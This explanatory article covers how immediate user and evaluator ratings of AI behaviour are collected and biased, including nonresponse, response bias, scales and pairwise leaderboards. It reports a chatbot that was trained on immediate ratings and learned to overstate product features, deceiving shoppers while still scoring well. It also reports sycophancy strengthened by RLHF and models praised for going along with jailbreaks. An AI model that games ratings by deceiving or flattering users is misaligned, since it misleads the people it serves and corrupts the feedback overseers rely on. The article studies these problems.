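# Asking Users and Evaluators to Judge AI Behaviour Right After an Interaction

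## What an immediate rating is and where it can go wrong

An immediate rating is a judgement of an AI system's behaviour that someone gives during an interaction or within minutes after it ends. The most familiar example is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer. Developers use these ratings to monitor products and to choose between and train models, and researchers use them to study how AI systems serve people.

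Suppose a user asks a chatbot which laptop to buy. The chatbot recommends one and says it has a touchscreen, which the user wanted. The answer is quick and clear, so the user clicks thumbs-up and orders the laptop. A week later it arrives without a touchscreen, but the developer's records still list the user as satisfied.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, staged this situation with 200 people recruited online. Each participant had to shop for an item with a required feature, asked a chatbot about the options, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. The researchers then told the buyers whether the item met the requirement and asked for a second rating. For a chatbot the researchers had trained to win high immediate ratings from a simulated customer, average satisfaction fell from 3.74 to 2.65. This training had taught the chatbot to overstate what the products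 could do, so the drop may be smaller for an ordinary assistant.

A *rater* is anyone who gives a rating. A *user* is a rater who took part in the interaction for their own purposes, like the laptop buyer. An *evaluator* is a rater recruited to judge AI behaviour, often from a transcript or on a set task. The shoppers in the experiment were evaluators because they were not really shopping for themselves. The *outcome* is what the interaction brought about, such as a correct answer, a good purchase or better health, regardless of how anyone rated it. A *hindsight rating* is one given after seeing a real or simulated outcome, like the shoppers' second score.

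### Ways of collecting ratings, and their uses

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons let users rate a single answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists them among the most common ways to collect feedback on models in everyday use. An end-of-session survey covers a whole conversation and may have only one question, as in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Data usage* page calls that survey "a simple product satisfaction metric". *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a longer survey, a pop-up with five-point scales for how useful, clear, harmless, relevant, accurate and trustworthy the conversation had been.

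In a side-by-side choice, or *pairwise comparison*, the rater sees two responses to the same request and says which is better. ChatGPT has shown such pairs to ordinary users, and the public website Arena uses people's choices to rank models, with a "tie" button for those who can't decide. In Anthropic's early work, paid labellers used an eight-point scale to mark how strongly they preferred one response, but the training used only which response they preferred.

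In a laboratory session or an online substitute, researchers give participants a questionnaire when the task is over. Other evaluators read transcripts without ever talking to the system, and mark each answer against written criteria.

Immediate ratings serve several purposes. Google collects thumbs, written comments and preference votes in AI Studio, its developer tool, to improve its products and machine-learning technologies, according to its *Feedback* policy. The study *Working with AI* (2025) used thumbs from Microsoft's Copilot to see which work activities drew the most favourable feedback. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that if they give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, it may use the entire conversation for training, even if they have opted out of training in general. Ratings also inform release decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes tests in which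 a small number of users try a candidate model while the company monitors their thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These tests came out well for a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew within days of release.

A biased rating can change a model most during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. People first compare responses, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which responses people will prefer. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If raters favour long answers, or answers that agree with them, the reward model learns that bias too, and training strengthens it. Lambert lists both among the biases that pass from the data into finished models. The second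 is called *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Developers now train on much besides human ratings, but *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) still gives human feedback a central role.

### From one click to a reported average

The buyer reads the chatbot's answer about the laptop, notices the thumb icons, and decides whether to rate the conversation. To rate it, the buyer works out what a thumbs up is supposed to mean, recalls the conversation, judges it by what they know at that moment, and clicks. The developer combines this click with the others and charts the share that were thumbs up. Errors can come from who answers, how they understand and answer the question, what they remember, and what they could have known.

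Most users never rate a response. In logs from Asta, a set of AI tools for scientific research, *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found voluntary thumbs ratings on less than 2% of reports. A low response rate causes *nonresponse bias* only if the users who don't respond differ from those who do in what the developer wants to measure. *Working with AI* raises this concern about its own Copilot data, since people who do one kind of task may rate more harshly than people who do another, and it adds a separate check on whether the AI completed the task.

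Those who do answer may be answering different questions. One user's thumbs-up means "correct", another's means "thank you". Graders with written criteria have the same trouble. For *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical language models, two people independently graded 128 answers and gave the same verdict on harm 82.8% of the time. That sounds like good agreement, but when nearly all the verdicts are the same, two graders will match often by luck. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa,

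κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it came to 0.22, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 78% of the answers. One grader had looked for harm in the content of an answer. The other looked at consequences, and so counted it as harm when an answer failed to convey urgent advice to someone who needed it. Neither was careless; the criteria had left the word open.

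A misread question is one cause of *response bias*, a systematic distortion of answers caused by the question, the setting or the rater's habits rather than the behaviour being judged. This bias can also affect models trained on the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) reports that the way researchers collect labels affects the performance of models trained on them.

Memory affects a rating more the longer the gap between the behaviour and the question. *Beyond Turing* (2019), a proposal for having users judge conversational agents, recommended thumbs icons on individual turns partly because they record an opinion on the spot. In a survey at the end of a long session, the rater has to compress dozens of exchanges into one number. A *recall effect* is any change in the judgement caused by how the rater remembers, forgets or summarises the experience.

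The laptop buyer made a different kind of error. The buyer did not know that the touchscreen claim was false, despite rating the answer at once, remembering it well and understanding the question. *Partial observability* means that the rater sees only part of what the system did or caused. Liang and colleagues built it into their experiment by giving the full table of product features to the chatbot but not to the shoppers.

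Ratings from ordinary use also suggest that users mark down only the harm they can see. Sharma and colleagues used an automatic classifier on more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Thumbs-up were more common than average in conversations with signs that the user had come to believe something false because of the assistant. They were much rarer in conversations with signs that the user had acted against their own values on its advice. The researchers' explanation is that users in the second group often voiced regret, while those in the first may not have known that anything was wrong. The cause remains uncertain because the data are observational and come only from people who chose to rate.

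Survey researchers have kept a similar list for decades under the name *total survey error*. *TED-On* (2019), which adapts the scheme to traces of online behaviour, separates errors of representation, where the respondents don't reflect the population, from errors of measurement, where the recorded answer doesn't match the true value. Nonresponse is an error of representation, while misunderstanding and bad memory are errors of measurement. The rater's ignorance is harder to classify. People are usually the best available source on their own political leanings, but even an honest, attentive rater can misjudge a chatbot's accuracy.

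### Random and systematic error

*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) uses a definition of error from survey statistics: any deviation of the data from the truth. Some error is random variation, which pushes some ratings up and others down. The rest is systematic error, or bias, which pushes ratings in one direction on average.

Suppose that shoppers would give a chatbot an average of 3.0 out of 5 after using what they bought, but that their immediate ratings average half a point higher because they haven't used the product yet. Suppose also that individual ratings vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, because tastes and moods differ. The average of *n* independent immediate ratings then centres on 3.5, with a standard error of 1/√*n*. It will usually fall between 3.0 and 4.0 with 16 ratings, between 3.4 and 3.6 with 400, and between 3.48 and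 3.52 with 10,000. Collecting more ratings narrows the range but leaves it centred half a point too high, so the ranges for the two larger samples exclude the true average of 3.0.

In general the expected squared error of such an average is

*b*² + σ²/*n*,

where *b* is the bias and σ the standard deviation of a single rating. More ratings shrink the second term towards zero and leave the first alone. In the example the total can never fall below 0.25, however many people click.

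When a developer only wants to know which of two models is better, the bias cancels if it raises both models' ratings by the same half point. Liang and colleagues give a case where the bias did not cancel. Alongside the chatbot described above, they tested a second one trained using ratings given after a simulated outcome. Straight after the conversation, the two were rated almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69. Once participants knew the outcome, the first chatbot's rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The immediate ratings were inflated for only the first chatbot, and a larger sample would not have corrected that.

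### Reliability and validity

The truth often can't be known at the time of rating, so researchers commonly check whether raters agree with one another. This tests the ratings' *reliability* but not their *validity*, which is whether they track what they are supposed to measure. For much of this subject, that means the outcome.

Reliability is often modest. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every conversation turn. All five agreed on about a quarter of the items, and the average kappa was 0.33. In the same paper, a language model's yes-or-no grades matched the most common human label 93% of the time where all five people agreed, and about 76% of the time where only two did. Automatic graders are thus also judged against human agreement, which is reasonable as long as the humans who agree are right.

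Raters may agree with one another and still be wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer questions that patients had posted on a telemedicine site, and asked four physicians to grade the answers for accuracy. They then showed 96 lay people a selection of these answers and real doctors' answers, without saying who had written which. The lay raters judged the low-accuracy answers valid 87% of the time and gave them an average of 4.06 out of 5 for trustworthiness. At that rate, any two raters would agree on whether a low-accuracy answer was valid at least three times in four. Doctors' answers did slightly worse, with 81% judged valid. GPT-3 is long out of date, and the "low accuracy" group included answers the physicians merely doubted as well as plainly wrong ones, but even allowing for this, agreement among lay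 raters is not a good measure of medical accuracy.

The raters in that study had no way to check the answers, so they relied on the same cues and erred in the same direction. Language models used as raters can share errors too. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026), which used nine of them to score political positions, warns that models with overlapping training data give correlated scores, and that high agreement is compatible with a measure that is "reliable and systematically wrong". Adding a tenth similar model would do little to correct errors the first nine share.

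Some kinds of consistency are better evidence of accuracy than others. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tested 330 combinations of model, question wording and answer format, and compared their scores with what patients had reported on a standard questionnaire. A typical rater's scores for different symptoms were highly consistent with one another (the median Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.91). Yet across raters, this consistency had almost no relation to validity, with a correlation of 0.02. A rater can produce consistent scores by applying one overall impression of a patient to every item. Raters whose scores stayed stable when the question was reworded did tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71.

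Such checks can expose a fragile measure, but testing its validity directly requires knowing the outcome. Liang and colleagues could do this because they had set up the shop. They scored each shopper's result as −1 for a purchase that lacked the required feature, 0 for no purchase, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. For the chatbot trained on hindsight, immediate ratings correlated with this score. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, there was no significant correlation (p = 0.47), and the average score was below zero, worse than if the shoppers had bought nothing.

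## Who is asked and who answers

Developers can wait for users to volunteer a rating, show a rating prompt in a random share of sessions, or pay recruited raters. The choice affects whose opinions they miss. Anyone can click a thumbs icon, but few people do. A random prompt reaches users who would never have looked for the icon, although they can still close it. Paid raters answer almost everything, but they may have little in common with the people who use the product.

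### How many people volunteer a rating

Google's programmers can rate every answer from Cider Chat, a coding assistant built into the company's own software. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 of them. The programmers had rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, spread over about 2% of conversations. The researchers think people lack a reason to interrupt their work to rate answers. The sample excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, so it leaves out programmers who tried the tool and quickly gave up.

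*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues at Tencent, 2026) reports 65 clicks on "dislike" in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant (0.16%). The same sessions contained 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones. People repeat themselves for many reasons, but if even a tenth of these requests were signs of dissatisfaction, that tenth would outnumber the dislikes by more than twenty to one. All of these users had volunteered to share their logs, so the sample was selective before anyone clicked. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites feedback rates of 0.5% to 5% for deployed systems more generally.

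Public logs of chatbot conversations usually have no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so researchers look for feedback in what users type. *WildFeedback* (2024) found expressions of satisfaction, such as "thank you", in 5,447 of 148,715 conversations (3.7%), and dissatisfaction in 13,582 (9.1%). In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback made up only 1.25% of user messages. The paper's explanation is that satisfied users often just end the conversation.

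Dissatisfied users leave too, so a developer can't treat silence as approval. Hong and colleagues looked at 2,000 complaints and found that over 83% of the conversations ended right after the assistant's poor reply to the complaint.

### How silence biases the average

Let *y* be the rating that a user would give if asked and willing, and *p* the probability that the user actually gives it. People with a high *p* count for more among the respondents, whose average is roughly the mean of *p* × *y* divided by the mean of *p*. Subtracting the true average of *y* leaves the nonresponse bias:

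bias ≈ Cov(*p*, *y*) / *p̄*,

where *p̄* is the mean response probability. The covariance is positive if people with good opinions are more likely to answer, negative if people with bad opinions are, and zero if answering has no linear relation to opinion.

Suppose that out of 10,000 users, 80% are satisfied and 1% of them answer, while 20% are dissatisfied and 4% of them answer. The developer then receives 80 satisfied and 80 dissatisfied responses, and underestimates satisfaction by 30 percentage points. The formula gives the same result if satisfied users are scored 1 and dissatisfied users 0. The mean response probability is 0.016, the mean of *p* × *y* is 0.008, and the covariance is 0.008 − (0.016 × 0.8) = −0.0048. Dividing the covariance by 0.016 gives −0.30.

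A higher response rate wouldn't necessarily make the respondents more representative. If 80% of users were satisfied, and a quarter of them answered along with every dissatisfied user, the response rate would be 40%. Respondents would still be split 50:50, because dissatisfied users would be four times as likely to answer.

This kind of bias also distorts comparisons between versions of a product. If an update raised true satisfaction from 80% to 90%, and satisfied and dissatisfied users each kept rating at the same rate as before, the share of positive ratings would rise from 50% to 69%, making the improvement look almost twice as large as it was. If the update changed only the rating button, and satisfied users became twice as likely to click it, the positive share would rise to 67% even though satisfaction hadn't changed.

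### Which interactions attract feedback

Complaints often outnumber praise in typed feedback, though this may not hold for other kinds of feedback. When Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of the programmers' messages, it labelled about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. People have a practical reason to type a complaint but not praise, since a complaint may get them a better answer.

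However, about 75% of the Claude ratings from late 2024 that Sharma and colleagues used were thumbs-up. That figure doesn't show whether satisfied or dissatisfied users were more likely to click. If both groups were equally likely to click, the true satisfaction rate was 75%. If dissatisfied users were four times as likely, it was 92%, and if satisfied users were twice as likely, it was 60%.

Praised answers from different sites can come from quite different kinds of requests. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat's users had received free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs, while the LMSYS users had come to Arena to compare models. In both collections, prompts that led to praise scored slightly higher on an automatic measure of toxicity than random prompts did. From reading examples, the researchers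 found that users tended to praise a model for going along with inappropriate requests. The praised prompts in LMSYS, many of which were jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safety rules), had the lowest average quality of any group. Those in WildChat had the highest, perhaps because users were pleased to get good answers to difficult, specific requests.

Thumbs ratings may rank work activities usefully even if selection makes the percentages wrong. *Working with AI* compared Copilot's thumbs ratings with a language model's judgements of task completion, which were available for every conversation. Across work activities, the two measures had a correlation above 0.75. This is only a rough check, because in a separate validation on other chat logs, the completion judgements agreed poorly with human labels, and people agreed poorly with one another.

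### Random prompts and the Claude Code survey

Claude Code's session survey shows users the question "How is Claude doing this session?", and they can give a rating or select "Dismiss". The feedbackSurveyRate setting, between 0 and 1, controls the probability that the survey appears in an eligible session. At 0.05, it would appear in about one eligible session in twenty.

Anthropic stores only the rating from this prompt, not the conversation. It then asks some users separately for permission to look at the session transcript, and they can choose "Yes", "No" or "Don't ask again". If they choose "Yes", the software uploads the conversation, including source code, after removing text that matches known patterns of API keys and tokens, the codes that give programs access to online services. "Don't ask again" declines the request and stops it from appearing in later sessions.

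Many sessions can never produce a rating. Users and organisations can switch the survey off directly, and it also disappears if they turn off telemetry, set a do-not-track option or block nonessential traffic. An organisation that blocks such traffic can turn the survey back on, but the ratings then go only to its own collection system. The transcript request also never appears in organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement or a policy against product feedback.

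The table follows 100,000 sessions through these steps, with invented numbers.

| Step | Sessions left | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | |
| Survey switched on | 80,000 | Users and organisations that block surveys or telemetry |
| Prompt appears | 4,000 | A random 95% |
| User gives a rating | 800 | People who dismiss or ignore the prompt |
| User shares the transcript | 80 | People who decline, or whose organisation rules out the request |

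Only the random step leaves the mix of sessions unchanged on average. Companies that block telemetry may do more sensitive work than others, and people who dismiss the prompt may be busy, bored or annoyed. The 80 transcripts come from people willing to upload their code, which is a problem if the developer uses them to find out why ratings are low. The adjustable rate can also bias the sample if users who dislike surveys lower it. A developer who knew every session's rate could correct for this by giving more weight to sessions with a low rate, but weighting cannot recover sessions where the rate is zero.

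With random prompting, the developer at least knows how many people saw the question. Suppose 640 of the 800 ratings are positive. The true share of satisfied users could then be anywhere from 16%, if none of the 3,200 people who saw the prompt and didn't answer were satisfied, to 96%, if all of them were. Only a higher response rate would narrow this range without further assumptions. But if the same 800 ratings had come from volunteers among the 80,000 eligible sessions, the range would have been even wider, from 0.8% to 99.8%.

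Sampling by session also gives heavy users more chances to answer, so the result describes the average session, and someone who codes all day counts many times. Anthropic's *Create surveys for your organization* describes a separate tool for companies that shows each employee a given survey once, at a natural break in their work, and reports the response rate. This comes closer to counting each person once. However, administrators can export the answers with employees' email addresses attached, which might discourage people with awkward answers from responding.

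### Recruited panels

Researchers who pay for ratings choose whom to ask. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries in late 2023 through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a sliding scale. For the UK and the US, the researchers recruited samples of 300 people to resemble the census. *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data to study personalised models, reports that these samples had quotas for age, gender and ethnicity.

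Before chatting, participants rated how much various qualities in an AI system mattered to them on a 100-point scale. They largely agreed about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, which averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54 with a standard deviation of 26, so some people cared a great deal about it and others hardly at all. A narrow panel could therefore misrepresent how much people want an AI to share their values, even if it fairly represented demand for factual answers.

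People from different backgrounds also tended to raise somewhat different subjects, though every subject attracted a mix of participants. This makes groups harder to compare. If older raters gave lower scores, they might be harsher judges, or they might have asked about subjects the models handled badly.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Even a perfect match on age, gender and ethnicity would not account for other differences, such as willingness to spend about 70 minutes rating chatbots for £9 an hour.

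Researchers choose specialists for their knowledge, so there is even less reason to expect them to resemble users. The four physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues could question medical answers that lay readers trusted. They would be much less useful for finding out whether a worried patient could understand an answer or would follow it.

### Survey answers written by language models

A paid panel is also of little use if its members let a chatbot answer for them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this among 250 people in the US who took a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. The researchers recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, anyone who pasted at least once per open-ended question, and anyone who admitted using AI. In the basic version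 of the survey, they flagged 8% of participants from Prolific and 83.7% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks.

The flagged answers were longer and more alike than the others. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, 11.1% of flagged participants wanted it deleted, compared with 29.6% of the rest. The two groups also differed significantly on six of nine multiple-choice questions about experiences and opinions.

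Of the 46 flagged people, 41 came from Mechanical Turk, so comparing them with the other participants is largely a comparison between two websites, and chatbots may not explain all the differences. Among flagged participants, 67.4% correctly answered a reading-comprehension question that current chatbots got right, compared with 90.9% of the rest. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. Careless clicking may be a bigger problem than AI-written answers for a rating form made up mostly of buttons.

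Asking participants not to use AI may reduce its use. The researchers flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to, down from four, though the difference could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they tried disabling copy and paste, but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. They also found that 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open-ended question.

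No participant appeared to use a browser agent, a program that can fill in the whole form by itself, but such agents were not yet widely available. In the researchers' tests, agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to take surveys meant for people, but researchers can't count on every agent doing so.

### Weighting and its limits

Weighting is meant to correct an unbalanced sample after the ratings are collected. Suppose half of all conversations are about code, where 90% of users are satisfied and 1% leave a rating. The other half are about images, where 50% are satisfied and 3% leave a rating. Image users supply three-quarters of the ratings, so the raw average is 60% when the true figure is 70%. A developer who knows how common each topic is can calculate satisfaction separately for code and images, then average the two equally to get 70%.

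The method works here because, within each topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. Morandi and Viswanathan simulated feedback with and without this condition. They took 20,000 chatbot answers that GPT-4 had already scored, sorted them by topic, and counted those with high scores as satisfactory, which came to about 62%. They then generated artificial feedback on the answers. When the chance of feedback depended only on the topic, weighting came within 0.2 percentage points of the true figure. When dissatisfied users could be up to ten times as likely to respond, the raw estimate was 26%, and weighting raised it only to 38%.

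In the earlier example, 80 of 10,000 users clicked thumbs-up and 80 clicked thumbs-down. Those counts would result if 80% of users were satisfied, with response rates of 1% for satisfied users and 4% for dissatisfied ones. They would also result if 50% were satisfied and everyone had a 1.6% chance of responding, or if only 20% were satisfied, with response rates of 4% for satisfied users and 1% for dissatisfied ones. Splitting the users by topic doesn't help, because each topic still has two counts and three unknowns.

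The developer therefore has to bring in outside information. Morandi and Viswanathan assumed that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users respond about two and a half times as often, with some leeway around both figures. This gave an estimate of 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. That is an improvement, but they had generated the feedback using response rates for satisfied users between 2% and 12%, so a guess of 7% was bound to be good.

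They suggest that a company could get both figures from its own feedback records. But the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up clicks isn't the ratio of the two response rates. In the example, the two kinds of click arrive in equal numbers even though dissatisfied users are four times as likely to click. To learn the real ratio, the company would have to find out what some of the users who didn't click thought.

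## How the question is put

The format of a question can change what the developer learns, even when the user's opinion stays the same. Suppose the laptop buyer found the chatbot's answer pleasant and useful, but twice as long as it needed to be. The buyer would probably give it a thumbs-up, and might rate it 4 on a five-point scale. But if the buyer saw it next to a shorter answer, they might choose the shorter one, and the developer would record a loss for the original.

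### Thumbs and rating scales

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating has only two values, and developers usually report the share that are positive. This leaves out how strongly people felt. An answer that everybody finds barely adequate can score 100%, while one that 70% love and 30% dislike scores 70%. Because there is no middle option, each rater also has to decide what counts as good enough.

On a five- or seven-point scale, the rater picks a number and the developer usually takes the average. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. It also hides the spread, since an average of 3 can come from all 3s or from equal numbers of 1s and 5s. Publishing the full distribution shows the spread, but users with the same opinion may still pick different numbers.

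Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, tested whether language models could predict the 1-to-5 ratings that 90 people in China had given to 6,474 assistant replies on topics such as recipes and travel. Without information about a user's past ratings, the models' predictions correlated only weakly with the actual scores (0.13 to 0.21). A model given notes on how the same user had rated other conversations reached 0.36. A score therefore clearly depends on the rater as well as the reply. The gain can't be attributed entirely to harsh or lenient scoring, because the notes covered users' tastes as well as their habits with the scale.

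Scores also tend to bunch near the top. In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), about 80% of ratings on a seven-point scale were above the midpoint, and people often gave a perfect 7. If two answers get a 7, the developer can't tell which was better. The rated model, Alpaca-7B, was small and early, so scores for better models would probably bunch even more.

Finally, averages can drift. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) reports that paid raters' scores for a chatbot depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different people were working. The researchers dealt with this by testing all four of their chatbots at the same time, a safeguard that is missing when a developer compares this month's average with last month's.

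### Pairwise comparison and the Bradley–Terry model

In a pairwise comparison, raters don't need a shared idea of what a 4 means, because they only have to say which response is better. Public leaderboards turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). Each chatbot *i* has a strength θᵢ, and the probability that it beats chatbot *j* is

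P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded votes. Arena then multiplies them by a constant and adds another, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, to get scores that look like the Elo ratings of chess players. By the usual convention, which *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) follows in ranking models on a French arena, a 400-point gap means tenfold odds of winning. For a gap of *D* points, this gives

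P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Suppose chatbot A wins 64 of 100 comparisons with chatbot B. Its odds of winning are 64/36, or about 1.78. The base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, and 400 × 0.25 = 100, so A is 100 points ahead. Readers who look only at leaderboard rank may not realise that a chatbot with this lead still loses more than a third of its comparisons with the lower-ranked one. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 76% of the time.

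Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, according to *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), so different results can produce the same score. A could earn its 64%, and the same 100-point gap, by winning 64 comparisons and losing 36, or by winning 28, tying 72 and losing none. Many people preferred B in the first case, while in the second nobody did and most people saw no difference.

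Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, kept ties separate by adding a parameter ν for how readily people declare one:

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν),

where η is A's advantage over B. For two equally strong chatbots η is 0, so the probability of a tie is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of about 0.22 gives ties 10% of the time, and a ν of about 3.7 gives them 65% of the time.

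### A ranking without a pass mark

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two strengths. Adding 500 points to every chatbot's score would not change any prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. *What Wins a Vote?* sets the average at 1000, while the formula in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* starts from 1500. Neither number marks the point at which a chatbot becomes good enough to use.

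A comparison shows only which answer raters prefer. If two chatbots both tell a user with crushing chest pain to lie down and wait until morning, and raters prefer the warmer one 64% of the time, it gets a 100-point lead. It would get the same lead if both had said to call an ambulance and raters had preferred the warmer one just as often. To learn whether either answer was acceptable, the developer has to ask that separately or add a reference answer that experts consider barely acceptable to the comparisons.

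Rating responses on a scale may not produce the same ranking as comparing them in pairs. Bansal and colleagues collected separate 1-to-7 ratings and pairwise choices for the same responses, then checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the comparison. In 58% of human comparisons, the two results didn't match. That figure overstates the disagreement, because it includes cases where a response won the comparison after both had received the same rating. Mismatches were also more common when raters saw the two responses as close in quality. Still, raters seemed to apply different standards in the two formats, giving higher ratings to answers packed with information but favouring accuracy in direct comparisons.

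The question format could even change which system looked better. The researchers built two systems that each picked the best of several Alpaca answers, one trained on ratings and the other on pairwise choices. When people judged by pairwise choice, the system trained on choices beat the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings beat it by 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the system trained on choices led by 4 points and the one trained on ratings led by 5.

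Comparisons also distort judgements. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which studied language models as judges, warns that seeing two answers together can magnify small differences in tone or style. Smith and colleagues found a similar effect in people who judged two versions of a chatbot that differed only in whether replies had a minimum length. The version with longer replies won 77% of the time when people read two whole conversations side by side, but its scores implied a win rate of only 58% when people rated one chatbot at a time. Some leaderboards now adjust votes for length and formatting.

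### Several questions instead of one

A single verdict combines accuracy, tone, speed and much else. To separate some of these, Petrova and colleagues had 23,404 people in the US and UK talk to two anonymous models at once, then pick a winner or declare a tie on four specific qualities and overall. Grok 3 ranked second of 28 models for task performance and reasoning, but eighth for communication style. The overall ranking wouldn't show this difference, which a company choosing a model for data analysis would want to know.

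People found it much harder to choose between the models on some qualities than on others. Only 10% of overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% on "trust, ethics and safety". The researchers suggest that the models may have been about equally safe, or that ordinary conversations gave people little chance to judge. A tie on the form could mean "both fine", "both bad" or "no idea", so the results can't show which explanation is right.

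Asking more questions doesn't guarantee separate answers. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses about mental health on eight five-point scales, including how severe any harm would be and how likely it was. These can differ, since a response could carry a tiny risk of severe harm, but the two scores had a correlation of 0.91. The psychiatrists apparently based both scores on a single impression of risk.

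Smith and colleagues suspect that people tell questions apart better when they see them together. When three questions about each reply appeared on the same screen, people called 70% of one chatbot's replies human-like but only 44% interesting. In the pairwise test, where people answered one question at a time, the wording made little difference to which chatbot won. The two tests differed in other ways too, so the layout may not explain the different results.

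### One response, one conversation or a pattern of behaviour

A rating also needs an object. Suppose the laptop buyer asks about screens, then delivery, then the warranty, and gets two excellent answers and one false one. A rating of 3 out of 5 for the conversation could come from this mixture or from three mediocre answers. If the final score is a weighted sum of the buyer's opinions of the individual turns,

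*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + *w*₃*s*₃,

then the developer has one number, *S*, and can't recover three opinions from it even if the weights are known.

The weights aren't known either, and they differ between studies. Smith and colleagues asked people to judge each reply as it came and then score the whole conversation. Judgments of later replies predicted the final score better than judgments of earlier ones. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) used the same kind of weighted sum for people searching for information and found that early turns counted for more. A developer who assumes a low score is about the last answer may therefore fix the wrong one.

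Rating every turn shows where a problem occurs, but it can miss faults that only appear over several turns, such as repetition or contradiction. Smith and colleagues found that whether it was better to rate turns or whole conversations depended on how the chatbots differed. One chatbot had no training on conversational data and often made little sense in context. People chatting with it and a trained chatbot at once preferred the trained one's reply 82% of the time after the first turn, while people reading finished conversations preferred the trained one only 70% of the time. For two chatbots that differed only in size, judging whole conversations revealed slightly more. These chatbots dated from 2021 or earlier, and few current models would have faults this easy to spot.

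Honesty is harder to rate than a single reply or conversation because it is a pattern across many. If a chatbot deceives users in 1% of conversations, 99 out of 100 users will have nothing to report, even if they are perfect judges. An evaluator who reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts has a 61% chance of seeing no deception (0.99⁵⁰). Measuring such behaviour takes a large set of conversations, or situations designed to provoke it, and a clear rule for what counts as deception, rather than an average of satisfaction scores.

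### What the wording requires the rater to know

After the conversation about the laptop, a developer could ask "Were you satisfied?", "Was the answer correct?" or "Did you check it?" The buyer could honestly answer yes, yes and no. The first answer describes the buyer's feelings, which the buyer knows best. The second is about a laptop the buyer hasn't seen. The third shows that the buyer didn't check, so the second was a guess. Claude Code asks "How is Claude doing this session?", which leaves users to decide which of these questions to answer.

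Asking users whether they checked an answer can change how a result looks. Suppose 1,000 users each say whether the answer they got was correct. Of the 200 who checked, 120 say yes, as do 720 of the 800 who didn't. A developer who asks only about correctness reports 84%, but the figure is 60% among those who checked and so have some basis for their answer. The 60% could be too low for users as a whole, since people may be more likely to check answers that look suspicious. Some people may also claim to have checked when they haven't.

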